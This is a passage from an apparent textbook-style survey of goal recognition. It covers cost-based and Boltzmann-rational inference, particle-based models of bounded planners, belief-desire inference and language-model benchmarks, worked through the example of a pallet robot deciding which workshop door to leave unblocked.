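The optimal planner did very well but took up to 35 minutes on a block problem, compared with about 53 seconds for the greedy one. The greedy planner probably did poorly with the blocks because Δ is the difference between two plan costs. The two plans may differ by only a step or two, so a small error in either cost can change the sign of Δ.

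These figures count a tie as a success, and with 10% of the block moves visible, six words on average shared first place. The score also doesn't depend on how high the winning probability is. A recogniser that gives the right goal a probability of 0.55 scores the same as one that gives it 0.95, although the first would send the pallet to the yard and the second would put it in front of a door.

### The pallet robot at point X

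Suppose the person in the workshop passes a point X in a corridor. Reaching the kiln takes 10 steps through X and 12 by the shortest route that avoids it, while reaching the lathe takes 12 steps through X and 10 by the shortest route that avoids it. The priors are equal and β is 1.

| Candidate goal | Cost through X | Cost avoiding X | Δ | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiln | 10 | 12 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
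| Lathe | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The two likelihoods happen to sum to one, so they equal the posteriors. Since p is 0.88, above the threshold of 0.7, the robot puts the pallet in front of the lathe. This has an expected total cost of 1 + 10 × 0.12 = 2.2, compared with 4 for the yard. If the person wants the lathe after all, the total cost is 11.

If a programmer got the sign of Δ wrong, the robot would calculate a p of 0.12 and block the kiln, which the person was probably walking towards.

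The 2009 filter keeps the kiln as a candidate goal, because 10 is the lowest possible cost, and drops the lathe. Even a robot that uses the worst-case rule would then block the lathe. The 2010 method gives the lathe a probability of 0.12, so the same robot takes the pallet to the yard.

The result also depends on the prior. The person's route through X is about 7.4 times as likely if they want the kiln as if they want the lathe. If the robot knew that fewer than 24% of people who come in at this hour want the kiln, seeing the person pass X would not raise p above 0.7, and the robot would go to the yard. Masters and Vered found that papers often assume equal priors, sometimes without making clear whether the method can handle unequal ones.

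### A shorter formula for people walking somewhere

Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, looked at the case in which the observer wants to know where somebody is walking. Ordinary route-finding software has no built-in way to find the best route that avoids a set of observed points, and the observer would have to repeat that search for every goal after every sighting. Masters and Sardina subtract the cost of the cheapest route of any kind:

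shorter Δ = cost of the cheapest route through the observed points − cost of the cheapest route

The second cost doesn't depend on the observations, so the software has to calculate it only once per goal. They prove that the two formulas give the same Δ unless every cheapest route to the goal passes through the observed points. If at least one cheapest route misses an observed point, avoiding the observations doesn't raise the cost, and the two subtractions are identical. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) shows that the proof also holds for planning in general.

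On randomly generated problems in maps from video games, the shorter formula always gave the same probabilities as the original. In maps made of connected rooms, it took three to seven seconds, while the original took from about one minute to more than three minutes. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, a 2026 paper on making plans easy to read, also compares the optimal plan that contains the observations with the optimal plan overall.

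In the exceptional case, the original formula gives a negative Δ and the shorter one gives zero. Masters and Sardina consider this case unimportant, partly because the order of the goals usually stays the same, but they describe a setting where it is routine. A passenger boards a London Underground train at Edgware Road and is still on it at Great Portland Street, with King's Cross, Moorgate and Liverpool Street further along the line. The shorter formula gives the three stations equal probability. The original ranks King's Cross first, because going there the other way round the Circle Line would be the longest detour of the three. Masters and Sardina doubt that this conclusion is valid.

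The kiln is also an exception, since its only 10-step routes go through X. The shorter formula gives it a Δ of 0 and a likelihood of 0.5, so p is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.12), or about 0.81. The robot still blocks the lathe. But if each detour added one step instead of two, the original formula would give 0.73 and the shorter one 0.65. The robot would go to the lathe door at 0.73 but to the yard at 0.65. Ranking the goals correctly is therefore not enough for an agent whose decisions depend on thresholds.

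Masters and Sardina also offer a version that needs only the person's starting point and current location. For each goal, it takes the length of the shortest path from the current location and subtracts the length of the shortest path from the start. It always ranks the goals in the same order as the shorter formula. Suppose X is four steps from the entrance, and the kiln is six steps away and the lathe eight.

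| Formula | Δ for the kiln | Δ for the lathe | p | Where the pallet goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2010) | −2 | 2 | 0.88 | Lathe door |
| Shorter | 0 | 2 | 0.81 | Lathe door |
| Start and current location only | −4 | −2 | 0.53 | Yard |

All three rank the kiln first. The last one gives a much lower p because both differences are negative, and the sigmoid is so flat there that it hardly distinguishes between them. Masters and Sardina noticed that its probabilities usually differed from those of the other two, and reduced the gap by adding a constant to every difference.

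### What the method assumes

The 2010 method assumes that every action has a predictable effect and that the observer and the person both know the starting state. It also makes four other assumptions that affect what an agent protects.

The observer's model of the actions has to match the person's. Masters and Vered note that observers usually judge efficiency by their own costs, so someone who plans perfectly by different costs can look irrational. Suppose the direct route to the lathe has stairs and the person is pushing a trolley. Their best route to the lathe that avoids X then takes 14 steps, not 10. The lathe's true Δ is 12 − 14 = −2, the same as the kiln's, and p should be 0.5. The robot doesn't know about the trolley, so it still calculates 0.88 and blocks the lathe. Its expected cost is 6, when the yard would have cost 4.

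The robot's list of candidate goals has to be complete. If someone passes X on the way to the bicycle shed, and the shed isn't on the list, the robot instead assigns a higher probability to their going to the kiln.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) notes that the planning approach cannot account for irreversible failures, because it assumes a plan always exists from the current state to each goal. If a potter accidentally breaks the only tray that fits the kiln, no plan that includes the accident ends with the potter using the kiln, so the formula gives that goal a likelihood of zero.

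The last assumption is that people prefer efficient plans, to a degree set by β. At a lower β, p at point X would be closer to 0.5.

The formula is also an approximation, because it compares only the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations with the lowest-cost plan that doesn't, and ignores how many such plans there are. Ramírez and Geffner give the example of a goal with four plans of equal cost, one of which fits the observations. The formula gives a likelihood of one half, although the method's premise about costs implies one quarter. If there were four 10-step routes to the kiln and only one passed X, the formula would put p at 0.81. Counting the routes would put it at about 0.68, and the pallet would go to the yard.

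### Language models as recognisers

A language model can score a list of goals without a planner. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models a formal description of the actions, the starting state, the candidate goals and some of the observed actions. Each model had to score every goal so that the scores added up to one, name the highest-scoring goal or goals, and then explain its choice. The models received no examples or extra training.

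The language models were compared with a recogniser based on *landmarks*, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. The recogniser works out the landmarks in advance and picks the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already observed. It comes from planning research but, unlike the 2010 method, doesn't search for plans each time, so these results don't show how language models compare with that method.

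The table gives accuracy, the percentage of problems in which the true goal was among those named. Precision, in brackets, also penalises naming extra goals.

| Recogniser | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | 100% seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8 (39.4) | 69.0 (63.7) | 98.8 (89.1) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 (27.6) | 76.7 (54.3) | 96.9 (94.2) |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 (14.9) | 45.5 (32.1) | 78.5 (66.3) |
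| GPT-4o | 44.3 (16.4) | 36.4 (22.6) | 44.8 (32.1) |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 (3.0) | 6.8 (6.3) | 24.5 (23.9) |

GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, was more accurate than the landmark recogniser when half of the actions or fewer were visible. This was partly because it named more goals, averaging 4.9 with 10% of the actions visible, compared with 1.3 for the landmark recogniser. With every action visible, its accuracy was slightly lower than the landmark recogniser's and its precision was higher. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time of the tests, improved with more evidence but stayed well behind. GPT-4o hardly improved at all, and Qwen often returned an empty or unusable answer.

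GPT-4o scored 100% on the campus problems at every level of observability, which Gusmão and colleagues attribute to its general knowledge. But those problems have only two candidate goals, and with 10% of the actions visible, GPT-4o named 1.9 of them on average.

A considerate agent usually does less harm by considering too many goals than by leaving out the right one. If the recogniser scores the kiln and the lathe equally, the pallet robot just goes to the yard, but if it returns only the lathe and the person wants the kiln, the robot blocks the kiln. With 10% of the actions visible, the landmark recogniser left out the true goal in 55% of problems and GPT-OSS-20B in 33%. On that measure the language model is the safer choice early on, though the robot would travel more.

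The landmark recogniser's best figures also overstate its performance. Abdelwahed and colleagues gave it five different plans for each goal. When they required it to get all five right, its precision was 13% with 10% of the actions visible, 54% with half of them visible and 93% with all of them visible.

The language models made some mistakes that a cost formula can't make. GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its own scores, and it tended to favour the first goal listed, so a robot that relied on it might block the kiln or the lathe depending on their order in the list. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes mistook a half-finished stack of blocks for the final one, because the prompt didn't mention that actions could be missing from the sequence. Gusmão and colleagues suggest asking for the reasoning before the scores, but they have not yet tested this.

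## Choosing a model of how people fall short of the best plan

The pallet robot gave the kiln a probability of 0.88 because it assumed the rationality parameter β was 1, and it can't determine the right value from anything in the workshop. People wander, forget things and take habitual detours, and how a recogniser models these lapses can change where the pallet goes.

### People as noisy planners

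Psychologists also run planners backwards to explain how people guess each other's goals, an approach called *Bayesian inverse planning*. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) starts with a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, have changed her mind, or have finished an errand.

Their model predicts one action at a time. For a given goal, the value of an action is minus the expected cost of reaching the goal by way of that action. Better actions are exponentially more likely:

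probability of an action = e^(β × value) ÷ (sum of e^(β × value) over all available actions)

This is the *Boltzmann model*, and people who behave as it predicts are *Boltzmann-rational*. They make small mistakes more often than large ones. Suppose someone at a corner has two routes to their goal, one two steps shorter than the other. They take the shorter one 88% of the time if β is 1, 65% of the time if β is 0.3 and half the time if β is 0. Ramírez and Geffner's formula applies the same curve once, to a whole plan, while the Boltzmann model applies it at every step.

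Baker and colleagues asked 16 people to watch dots move through small mazes with three marked goals and to rate how likely each goal was whenever the animation paused. Another 16 people saw the path first and then judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. The table shows the correlation between four models' predictions and the average ratings (1 is a perfect match), with the best-fitting β in brackets.

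| What the model assumes | Judging along the way | Judging afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One goal that never changes | 0.82 (0.5) | 0.57 (0.5) |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 (2.0) | 0.95 (0.5) |
| One goal, with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 (2.5) | 0.58 (1.0) |
| Only the latest move matters | 0.96 (2.5) | 0.91 (2.5) |

In the first task, the best β ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 across models, even though every model used the same mazes and ratings. A model with one fixed goal can only treat a change of direction as noise, so it needs a low β. β therefore partly measures whatever the rest of the model leaves out, so a designer can't safely copy a value from one recogniser to another.

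### What β does to the pallet

The person in the workshop has passed point X, which is on the shortest route to the kiln but adds two steps to the route to the lathe. With equal priors, the probability that they want the kiln is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2β)).

| β | p (kiln) | Where the pallet goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | Yard |
| 0.125 | 0.56 | Yard |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | Yard |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | Lathe door |
| 1 | 0.88 | Lathe door |
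| 2 | 0.98 | Lathe door |

The robot switches from the yard to the lathe door at a β of about 0.42, where p reaches 0.7. Below that value it keeps both the kiln and the lathe open.

Published estimates of β fall on both sides of that point. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) fitted the Boltzmann model to people's guesses about goals in two puzzles, with a cost of 1 per action, as in the workshop. The best-fitting β was 0.125 in a maze, the lowest value they tried, and 2.0 in a block-stacking puzzle. With a β of 0.125, the pallet would go to the yard, and with 2.0 it would go in front of the lathe.

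Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate people's rationality β depends here on the caring coefficient α. With α at 1, if the true β is 0.3 and the robot assumes 1, it uses the lathe door at an expected total cost of 4.5, when the yard would have cost 4. If the true β is 1 and the robot assumes 0.3, it uses the yard at a cost of 4, when the lathe door would have cost 2.2, so underestimating is worse. With α at 2, overestimating costs 4.1 more than the right choice and underestimating only 0.6 more. Overestimating also leaves somebody who wanted the lathe blocked, while underestimating makes the robot walk further than it needed to.

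A low β also makes the robot cautious only when its priors are balanced. If 80% of the people who come in at this hour want the kiln, a robot with a β of 0 ignores the person's route, keeps p at 0.8 and blocks the lathe.

### Growing more confident as someone wanders

Ramírez's thesis and the published code set β to 1 and leave developers to choose any other value. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) shows that a fixed β gives strange results when behaviour is even slightly wasteful.

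Masters and Sardina call one route *uniformly less rational* than another if it raises the cost of reaching every goal by the same amount, as walking in a circle does. Since the circle doesn't favour any goal, an observer shouldn't become more confident about which goal the agent is pursuing. But they prove that Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives the leading goal a higher probability in this case.

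This happens because of the 1 in the denominator of the likelihood, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(βΔ)). When Δ is small, the 1 lowers the leading goal's score more than the others'. As Δ rises for every goal, the 1 becomes negligible and the leading goal's advantage grows.

This can change where the robot puts the pallet. Suppose the shortest route to the kiln is 10 steps and passes through X. The shortest route to the lathe is also 10 steps, but going through X takes 11. With Masters and Sardina's shorter formula, Δ is 0 for the kiln and 1 for the lathe. That makes p, the probability of the kiln, 0.65, so the robot takes the pallet to the yard. If the person then walks in a four-step circle, Δ becomes 4 for the kiln and 5 for the lathe, p rises to 0.73, and the robot blocks the lathe with the pallet.

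In one of the paper's examples, somebody zigzags across a grid with three goals. Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives one goal a probability of 0.98 and, about six steps later, gives another 0.99. A rival formula divides the cost of the cheapest route by the cost of the cheapest route through the observed points. Its fault is instead that it gives more and more probability to whichever goal is furthest away as the behaviour gets more wasteful.

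The remedy has two parts. Masters and Sardina remove the 1 from the denominator, so that a goal's score is simply e^(−βΔ). They also let β depend on the behaviour, using a *rationality measure*:

rationality measure = the highest value, over all candidate goals, of (cost of the cheapest route ÷ cost of the cheapest route through the observed points)

The measure is 1 if the behaviour is efficient for at least one goal, and it falls when the behaviour is wasteful for all of them. For example, if someone may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup, peeling potatoes keeps the measure at 1 because it is efficient for making boiled potatoes. Heating the oven lowers it because none of the three dishes needs an oven. β is the measure raised to a power that sets how fast confidence drops, and the paper's tables use a power of 2.

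| Behaviour | Original sigmoid, β = 1 | Masters and Sardina's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to X | p = 0.65, yard | p = 0.73, lathe door |
| To X, then a four-step circle | p = 0.73, lathe door | p = 0.62, yard |

With the remedy, the measure after the circle is 10 ÷ 14, or 0.71, so β drops to 0.51. In the paper's test with loops, the leading goal's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.58 after one loop and to 0.34 by the tenth visit to the same spot, which is close to an even split among three goals.

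Masters and Sardina also prove that the remedy never changes the ranking of the goals. It can make the robot less sure that the person wants the kiln, but it can't rank the lathe first. This is a limitation when the person's mistake is informative, as when someone walks confidently to a locked door without the key.

### A person who plans only a few steps ahead

The Boltzmann model assumes that a person has worked out the value of every action and then sometimes picks a bad one. Many real mistakes come from not thinking far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and others, builds this kind of mistake into a recogniser called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. Its model of a person has four steps:

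1. The person draws a random *search budget*, which is the number of states they will consider before they stop planning. Medium budgets are the most likely, and very large ones are rare.
2. They search for a way to the goal. They usually explore states that look promising, judging by the cost so far plus a rough estimate of the cost still to come, but sometimes explore others.
3. When the budget runs out, they have a *partial plan* that leads to the last state they considered, and they carry it out.
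4. When the partial plan ends, or something unexpected happens, they draw a new budget and plan again.

The rough estimate in step 2 can leave out obstacles such as locked doors, so the person may head for something that looks close and get stuck.

There are far too many possible plans for an observer to check them all. So the method keeps a limited set of guesses, called *particles*, each made up of a goal and a plan that somebody with that goal might have made. After each new observation, it does the following:

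1. It extends any particle whose plan has run out, using the four steps above. The other particles need no new planning, which keeps the method fast.
2. It multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the new observation if that particle were right. A goal's probability is its particles' share of the total weight.
3. If a few particles hold most of the weight, it *resamples*, which means that it drops poor particles and copies good ones.
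4. It then *rejuvenates* the particles by proposing changes to them. One kind of change swaps in a new goal, favouring those that look close to where the person is now. Another replans from around the moment when the particle's plan parted from what the person actually did. A standard acceptance test stops these changes from distorting the probabilities.

Resampling can delete every particle for a goal, and a considerate agent then leaves that goal unprotected even under the worst-case rule. Rejuvenation can restore particles for that goal.

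Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method on mazes with three gems, some behind locked doors, where each key works only once. In one maze, a person picks up a key and later turns back for a second one, because the blue gem is behind two doors. The method first favours the yellow gem and switches to blue when the person turns back. They compared it with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes Boltzmann-rational behaviour for each goal and applies Bayes' rule. The comparison method kept a high probability on yellow even after the person turned back, because under Boltzmann noise, people are fairly likely to undo their own actions.

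In another maze, the person uses their only key on the first of the two doors without collecting the other keys, and can then never reach the blue gem. The method rules out the red gem as the goal when the person walks past its door, and identifies the blue gem when they unlock the first door. Across ten paths, the method's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the guesses of eight human observers, versus 0.51 for the comparison method.

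Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured how often each method ranked the true goal first. Each cell below gives the percentage after a quarter, half and three quarters of the path. The last column shows a version of the comparison method that saw the test paths in advance, which would be impossible in practice.

| Problem | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Inverse reinforcement learning | The same, with the paths in advance |
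|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 goals | 53, 56, 67 | 33, 42, 92 | 42, 44, 86 |
| Gems and keys, 3 goals | 74, 74, 74 | 33, 33, 33 | 44, 60, 80 |
| Spelling with blocks, 5 goals | 78, 84, 91 | 42, 49, 56 | 73, 80, 96 |
| Attacks on servers, 20 goals | 65, 87, 87 | 5, 5, 5 | 94, 100, 100 |

The ordinary comparison method did poorly outside the taxi problem largely because its calculations never settled on stable values. When given the paths in advance, it was ahead on every problem by the three-quarter mark. But in the gem mazes it still gave the true gem an average probability of only 0.42, compared with 0.61 for Sequential Inverse Plan Search. A robot with thresholds like the pallet robot's would therefore narrow its protection less often with the comparison method.

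The test favoured Sequential Inverse Plan Search because the flawed paths came from the same model of planning that the method assumes, with the same settings. But on paths made by five human volunteers, it still ranked the right goal first in 79% of the gem mazes and 73% of the spelling problems after three quarters of the path. These runs used ten particles per goal and no rejuvenation, so they don't show how well the method recovers a deleted goal.

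### Protecting someone who has already blundered

Ramírez and Geffner's method rules out any goal that somebody has put beyond their own reach, as when the potter broke the only tray that fits the kiln. The Boltzmann model has a similar problem. Alanqary and colleagues showed 18 people a maze in which somebody wastes a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem. The observers named the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they knew the person could no longer get it. At that point, the Boltzmann model lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow one, the only gem the person could still reach without a key.

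A considerate agent that relies on such a model stops protecting a goal just when the person most needs help with it. Suppose a potter snaps their key in the lock of the kiln door. A recogniser that assumes people's goals are reachable then sets p to 0, and the agent leaves its pallet in front of the door because that is now the easiest place to put it. A caretaker with the right tools could have opened the door in five minutes, but the pallet is now in the way. The worst-case rule gives the same result.

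To prevent this, the robot has to recognise the goal and also score each state by what the potter could do with other people's help. If it counts only the potter's own actions, it will treat the kiln as out of reach once the key has snapped, so blocking the door will seem harmless.

*Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* accounts for unreachable goals by making a goal's solvability part of its prior probability, using a planner that can establish when a goal has no solution. This suits goals that were impossible from the start. The kiln was reachable when the potter came in, so its prior should not change, and the likelihood should include the snapped key as a mistake a potter could make.

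People also make mistakes about the goal itself. In Alanqary and colleagues' block puzzle, a person who wants to spell "pear" stacks "paer". Observers recognised "pear" as soon as the letters were in place, but the Boltzmann model rated words such as "reap" as more likely because they take fewer moves to reach from "paer". An assistant that used the Boltzmann model would keep the wrong letters free. To avoid this, Alanqary and colleagues extended Sequential Inverse Plan Search to allow that people sometimes briefly pursue a scrambled version of their goal, or slip and carry out an action they didn't plan.

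### Inefficient behaviour that is easy to read

Some inefficient behaviour is quite easy to interpret. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (2022) analyses an experiment by Inbal Berkovitz and Avi Parush in which 30 people watched a robot arm move towards one of two objects and pressed a key as soon as they knew which. The arm followed 14 paths, from straight lines to wide curves. People tended to answer fastest on the path that stayed furthest from the other object, which was the straight line for one object but the most roundabout path in the experiment for the other. They were slowest on paths that partly overlapped paths to the other object.

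Three recognisers that assume efficiency, including Ramírez and Geffner's, explained 39% of the variation in people's response times. A new recogniser that also compared the movement with a library of known paths explained 69%. The paper suggests that people remembered the curved paths from earlier trials and recognised them when they reappeared. These percentages come from 14 paths in a single task and concern response times, not accuracy. The efficiency-based recognisers still identified the right object, often sooner than people did. The experiment suggests that a considerate agent can infer a lot about someone's goal from a roundabout route if it has seen people take that route before.

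The park example comes from GRAIL, a 2026 method by Elhadad and colleagues that learns such routes from demonstrations. It trains a separate imitation model for each candidate goal, using recordings of people or programs pursuing that goal. It then compares a new path with what each model would have done and picks the goal with the closest match. GRAIL needs no planner and does not assume that behaviour is efficient.

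In a test based on the park example, an agent always went north before turning east when heading for one of two goals. Given 20% to 40% of the path, all three versions of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly. The comparison method, which learns efficient behaviour for each goal by trial and error, had F1 scores between 0.3 and 0.5, which is no better than guessing between two goals. F1 combines precision with the share of true goals found.

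The table gives F1 scores from other tests in the same small grid. In the wasteful paths, the agent made pointless turns before every move. Cloning copies the demonstrated actions directly. The adversarial version trains until a second program can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations.

| Behaviour | Candidate goals | Share of path seen | Comparison method | GRAIL, cloning | GRAIL, adversarial |
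|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Wasteful | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Wasteful | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Efficient | 2 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Efficient | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

GRAIL did best with wasteful behaviour and many goals. The comparison method did better when there were two goals and very little of the path had been observed, or when behaviour was efficient and there were few goals. Scores varied a lot between the ten runs, so the smaller gaps don't mean much. The cloning version needed only seven demonstrations and about five seconds of training per goal.

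Seven past visits could be enough to correct the robot's mistake about the person whose trolley keeps them off the stairs. But Elhadad and colleagues did not test GRAIL on people. They invented the habits and errors in their tests, and demonstrated the same ones in training. They also leave calibrated scores to future work. GRAIL's current scores measure how closely actions match and aren't probabilities, so the robot couldn't compare them with 0.7. Demonstrations can also mislead if the robot was already blocking doors when it collected them, because they then show where people ended up rather than where they wanted to go.

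### Whether a model of error can explain anything

A recogniser that allows for mistakes can in principle explain any behaviour by any goal. Somebody walking to the lathe could be a potter who has taken several wrong turns. If that explanation were always as good as the obvious one, that the person wants to use the lathe, the robot would learn nothing about people's goals from watching them, just as when β is zero.

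However, a probabilistic model that allows for more mistakes must give less probability to the right actions, because the probabilities of everything a person might do add up to one. Baker and colleagues note that a low β fits most paths moderately well and none of them closely. In the model that best fitted Alanqary and colleagues' observers, people slip on about 5% of steps. One wrong step by a potter is therefore unremarkable, but five in a row have a probability of about one in three million. Someone who wants the lathe would take the same five steps about three quarters of the time.

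Planning errors can explain behavior with fewer mistakes, since one forgotten key can account for a long walk in the wrong direction. But they still have to fit the details of what the person did. In an example from Alanqary and colleagues, someone who turns back one step from the front door may have made a slip, but someone who turns back at the bus stop more likely forgot something when they set out.

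The experiments mostly count against the objection. Baker and colleagues tested their models on data they had not used for fitting, which penalises flexibility that only captures chance patterns, and the model with changing goals still did best. The model with a possible stop on the way is also more flexible than the one with a single fixed goal, but it did no better when people judged afterwards (0.58 against 0.57). Alanqary and colleagues removed one kind of error at a time from their model. The full model matched observers best overall in both puzzles, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.86, and stayed ahead in most of the settings they tried. Simpler models did slightly better when the only errors were slips.

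These tests have a weakness that matters for protection. They mostly measure agreement with human observers, who may share the designers' assumptions about which mistakes are normal, and the designers built the test paths to contain those mistakes. The tests also can't handle perfectly regular errors. A potter who always goes to the lathe by mistake behaves like someone who wants the lathe. The recogniser infers that the potter wants the lathe only because its designer assumed such errors are rare. Further watching would not correct this, so the robot would have to ask the potter.

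## Allowing for people who are exploring, undecided or misinformed

A potter who takes a wrong turn still wants the kiln and knows where it is. Other people walk through a workshop before they have decided what they want, or with a mistaken idea of where things are. Their routes may make perfect sense to them and still mislead an observer who assumes a settled goal and correct knowledge. Three kinds of behaviour can look like the pursuit of a goal:

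- *Looking*: the person goes somewhere to find something out, such as whether a machine is free.
- *Trying*: the person uses something to learn whether they like it.
- *Acting on a false belief*: the person has a goal and takes an efficient route, but to the wrong place.

Suppose the person in the workshop passes point X only because they can see from there whether the kiln is free. They are equally likely to end up at the kiln or the lathe. The robot compares routes as before, gives the kiln a probability p of 0.88, and leaves the pallet at the lathe door, expecting a total cost of 2.2. But the person needs the lathe half the time, so the true expected cost is 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6, compared with 4 for leaving the pallet in the yard.

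The robot is right that the person prefers the route through X, but it wrongly assumes that they also prefer the machine at the end of it. With a lower β, the robot would have sent the pallet to the yard, but it would also discount good evidence from people who do want the kiln.

### Inferring beliefs and wants together

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) proposed a model that infers a person's beliefs and desires at the same time. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested such a model with stories about food trucks.

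In one story, a hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks visit the campus, which has only two parking spots. The student sees the Korean truck in the near spot but walks past it and around a building until he can see the far spot. He finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched an animation of this, in which the Mexican truck never appears, judged that he wanted Mexican food most and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot.

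If the student liked Korean food best, he would have stopped at the first truck, and if he preferred Lebanese to Korean, he would have stayed at the second. The walk was worth the effort only if he thought he had a fair chance of finding the Mexican truck.

A recogniser that considers only the trucks on campus would treat the walk past the Korean truck as evidence that the student did not want to eat there. A robot that then parked in front of that truck would block the student's second choice just before he needed it.

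The model describes a person who sees only what is in their line of sight, starts with some belief about the far spot, and updates it when they see the spot. Each truck has a value for them, and each step carries a small penalty. The observer considers every combination of starting belief and truck values, works out how likely the observed walk would be under each, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each combination is given the walk.

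The same calculation applies to the pallet. Suppose the lathe used to stand beside the kiln, and half the people who come in don't know that it has moved. Someone who wants the lathe and thinks it is still there will take the route through X as readily as someone who wants the kiln.

| Goal | What the person believes | Prior | Likelihood of passing X | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiln | Either | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
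| Lathe | The lathe has moved | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Lathe | The lathe is still beside the kiln | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Allowing for the false belief lowers p from 0.88 to 0.64, so the robot takes the pallet to the yard. If just a fifth of people hadn't heard, p would be 0.76 and the robot would still block the lathe.

Baker and colleagues showed 16 people 73 versions of the story, with different layouts, trucks and routes. The participants rated how much the student wanted each truck and what he had first believed about the far spot. The table gives the correlation between these ratings and the predictions of four models.

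| Model | Wants | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Rules of thumb about the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The second model can't represent a false belief, so its failure to infer beliefs is unsurprising. It also did worse at inferring what people want, which matters more for protecting them. Even an agent that only needs to know what people want may have to model their beliefs to find out.

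In a second experiment, 176 people saw only the route and had to infer where three food carts stood. They knew the walker's food preferences and that the walker's two favorite carts might be closed. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91. A robot could reason the same way about a room it can't see. If a potter looks into the kiln room and turns back, the kiln is probably busy.

Like the maze studies, both experiments measure agreement with onlookers, since a moving triangle has no real desires to compare their answers with. Baker and colleagues also assume that the walker's desires stay the same throughout an episode, so their model can't represent someone who learns on the way what they want. The model has no separate goal of finding something out, but it can still predict some looking when that helps the student get lunch. If the building had a window onto the far spot,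 the model would sometimes predict that the student goes to the window first.

### People who remember wrongly

One source of false beliefs is forgetting. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulated people who act sensibly on faulty memories. Their test is a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of its two arms. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm holds the reward, but the person has to remember the object on the way up.

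With a perfect memory, the simulated person looks once and goes to the correct arm. If each memory of the object has a 40% chance of vanishing at every step, the person lingers to look several times. At 70%, they walk away, forget, and go back to check. With no memory at all, they go straight to one arm at random without looking, so they would seem to an observer to know where they were going.

Zhu and colleagues then estimated each person's rate of forgetting from their movements, and the average error fell by 90% within 45 steps. An assistant that used these estimates mostly left people with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and told people with almost no memory which way to go. The simulated people forgot in exactly the way the method assumes, so it is unclear how well this would work with real people.

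An observer can also track what someone has had a chance to see. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with two maps of a house, one of where things are and one of where a person thinks they are. Whenever the robot sees the person, it estimates their route since the last sighting and which objects they would have seen along it. It updates only those objects on the person's map, and any remaining difference between the maps is a false belief.

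In the test, somebody comes home to find that most objects in the house have moved. The robot's map of the person's beliefs was off by about 0.36 metres per object on average, though flaws in the simulator caused some of that error. Kolb and colleagues assume that people notice everything in view, so the robot would miss the false beliefs of somebody who looked at an object without noticing it.

A robot that detects a false belief can also correct it. In an example from *MindPower* (2025), David leaves a mug on the table, Mia puts it in the dishwasher, and David comes back and looks around. The robot infers that he thinks the mug is still on the table, tells him that it isn't, and fetches the mug. Telling a woodturner that the lathe has moved could likewise save the pallet robot a trip to the yard.

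*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) turns such stories into a live test in which the robot must decide when to step in. It should act only when a person's false belief gets in the way of what they are doing. The paper's own system, which keeps a table of where each object is and where each person thinks it is, stepped in at the right time in about 36% of the cases that called for it and completed 14.4% of tasks. Without the table, it completed none. GPT-5.4 managed about 11% and 3.8%. Most other models almost never acted, so they scored almost perfectly on the cases where no help was needed.

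Newer models are better at related problems, though false beliefs are still a weak point. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models as household robots over simulated weeks. In one case, somebody asks for an apple without knowing that a housemate had it thrown away. The best models from six developers, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, passed an average of 66.1% of the episodes about what each person knows, believes or wants, with individual models ranging from 26.7% to 86.7%. Their average was 87.4% on episodes that tested memory for people's habits and preferences.

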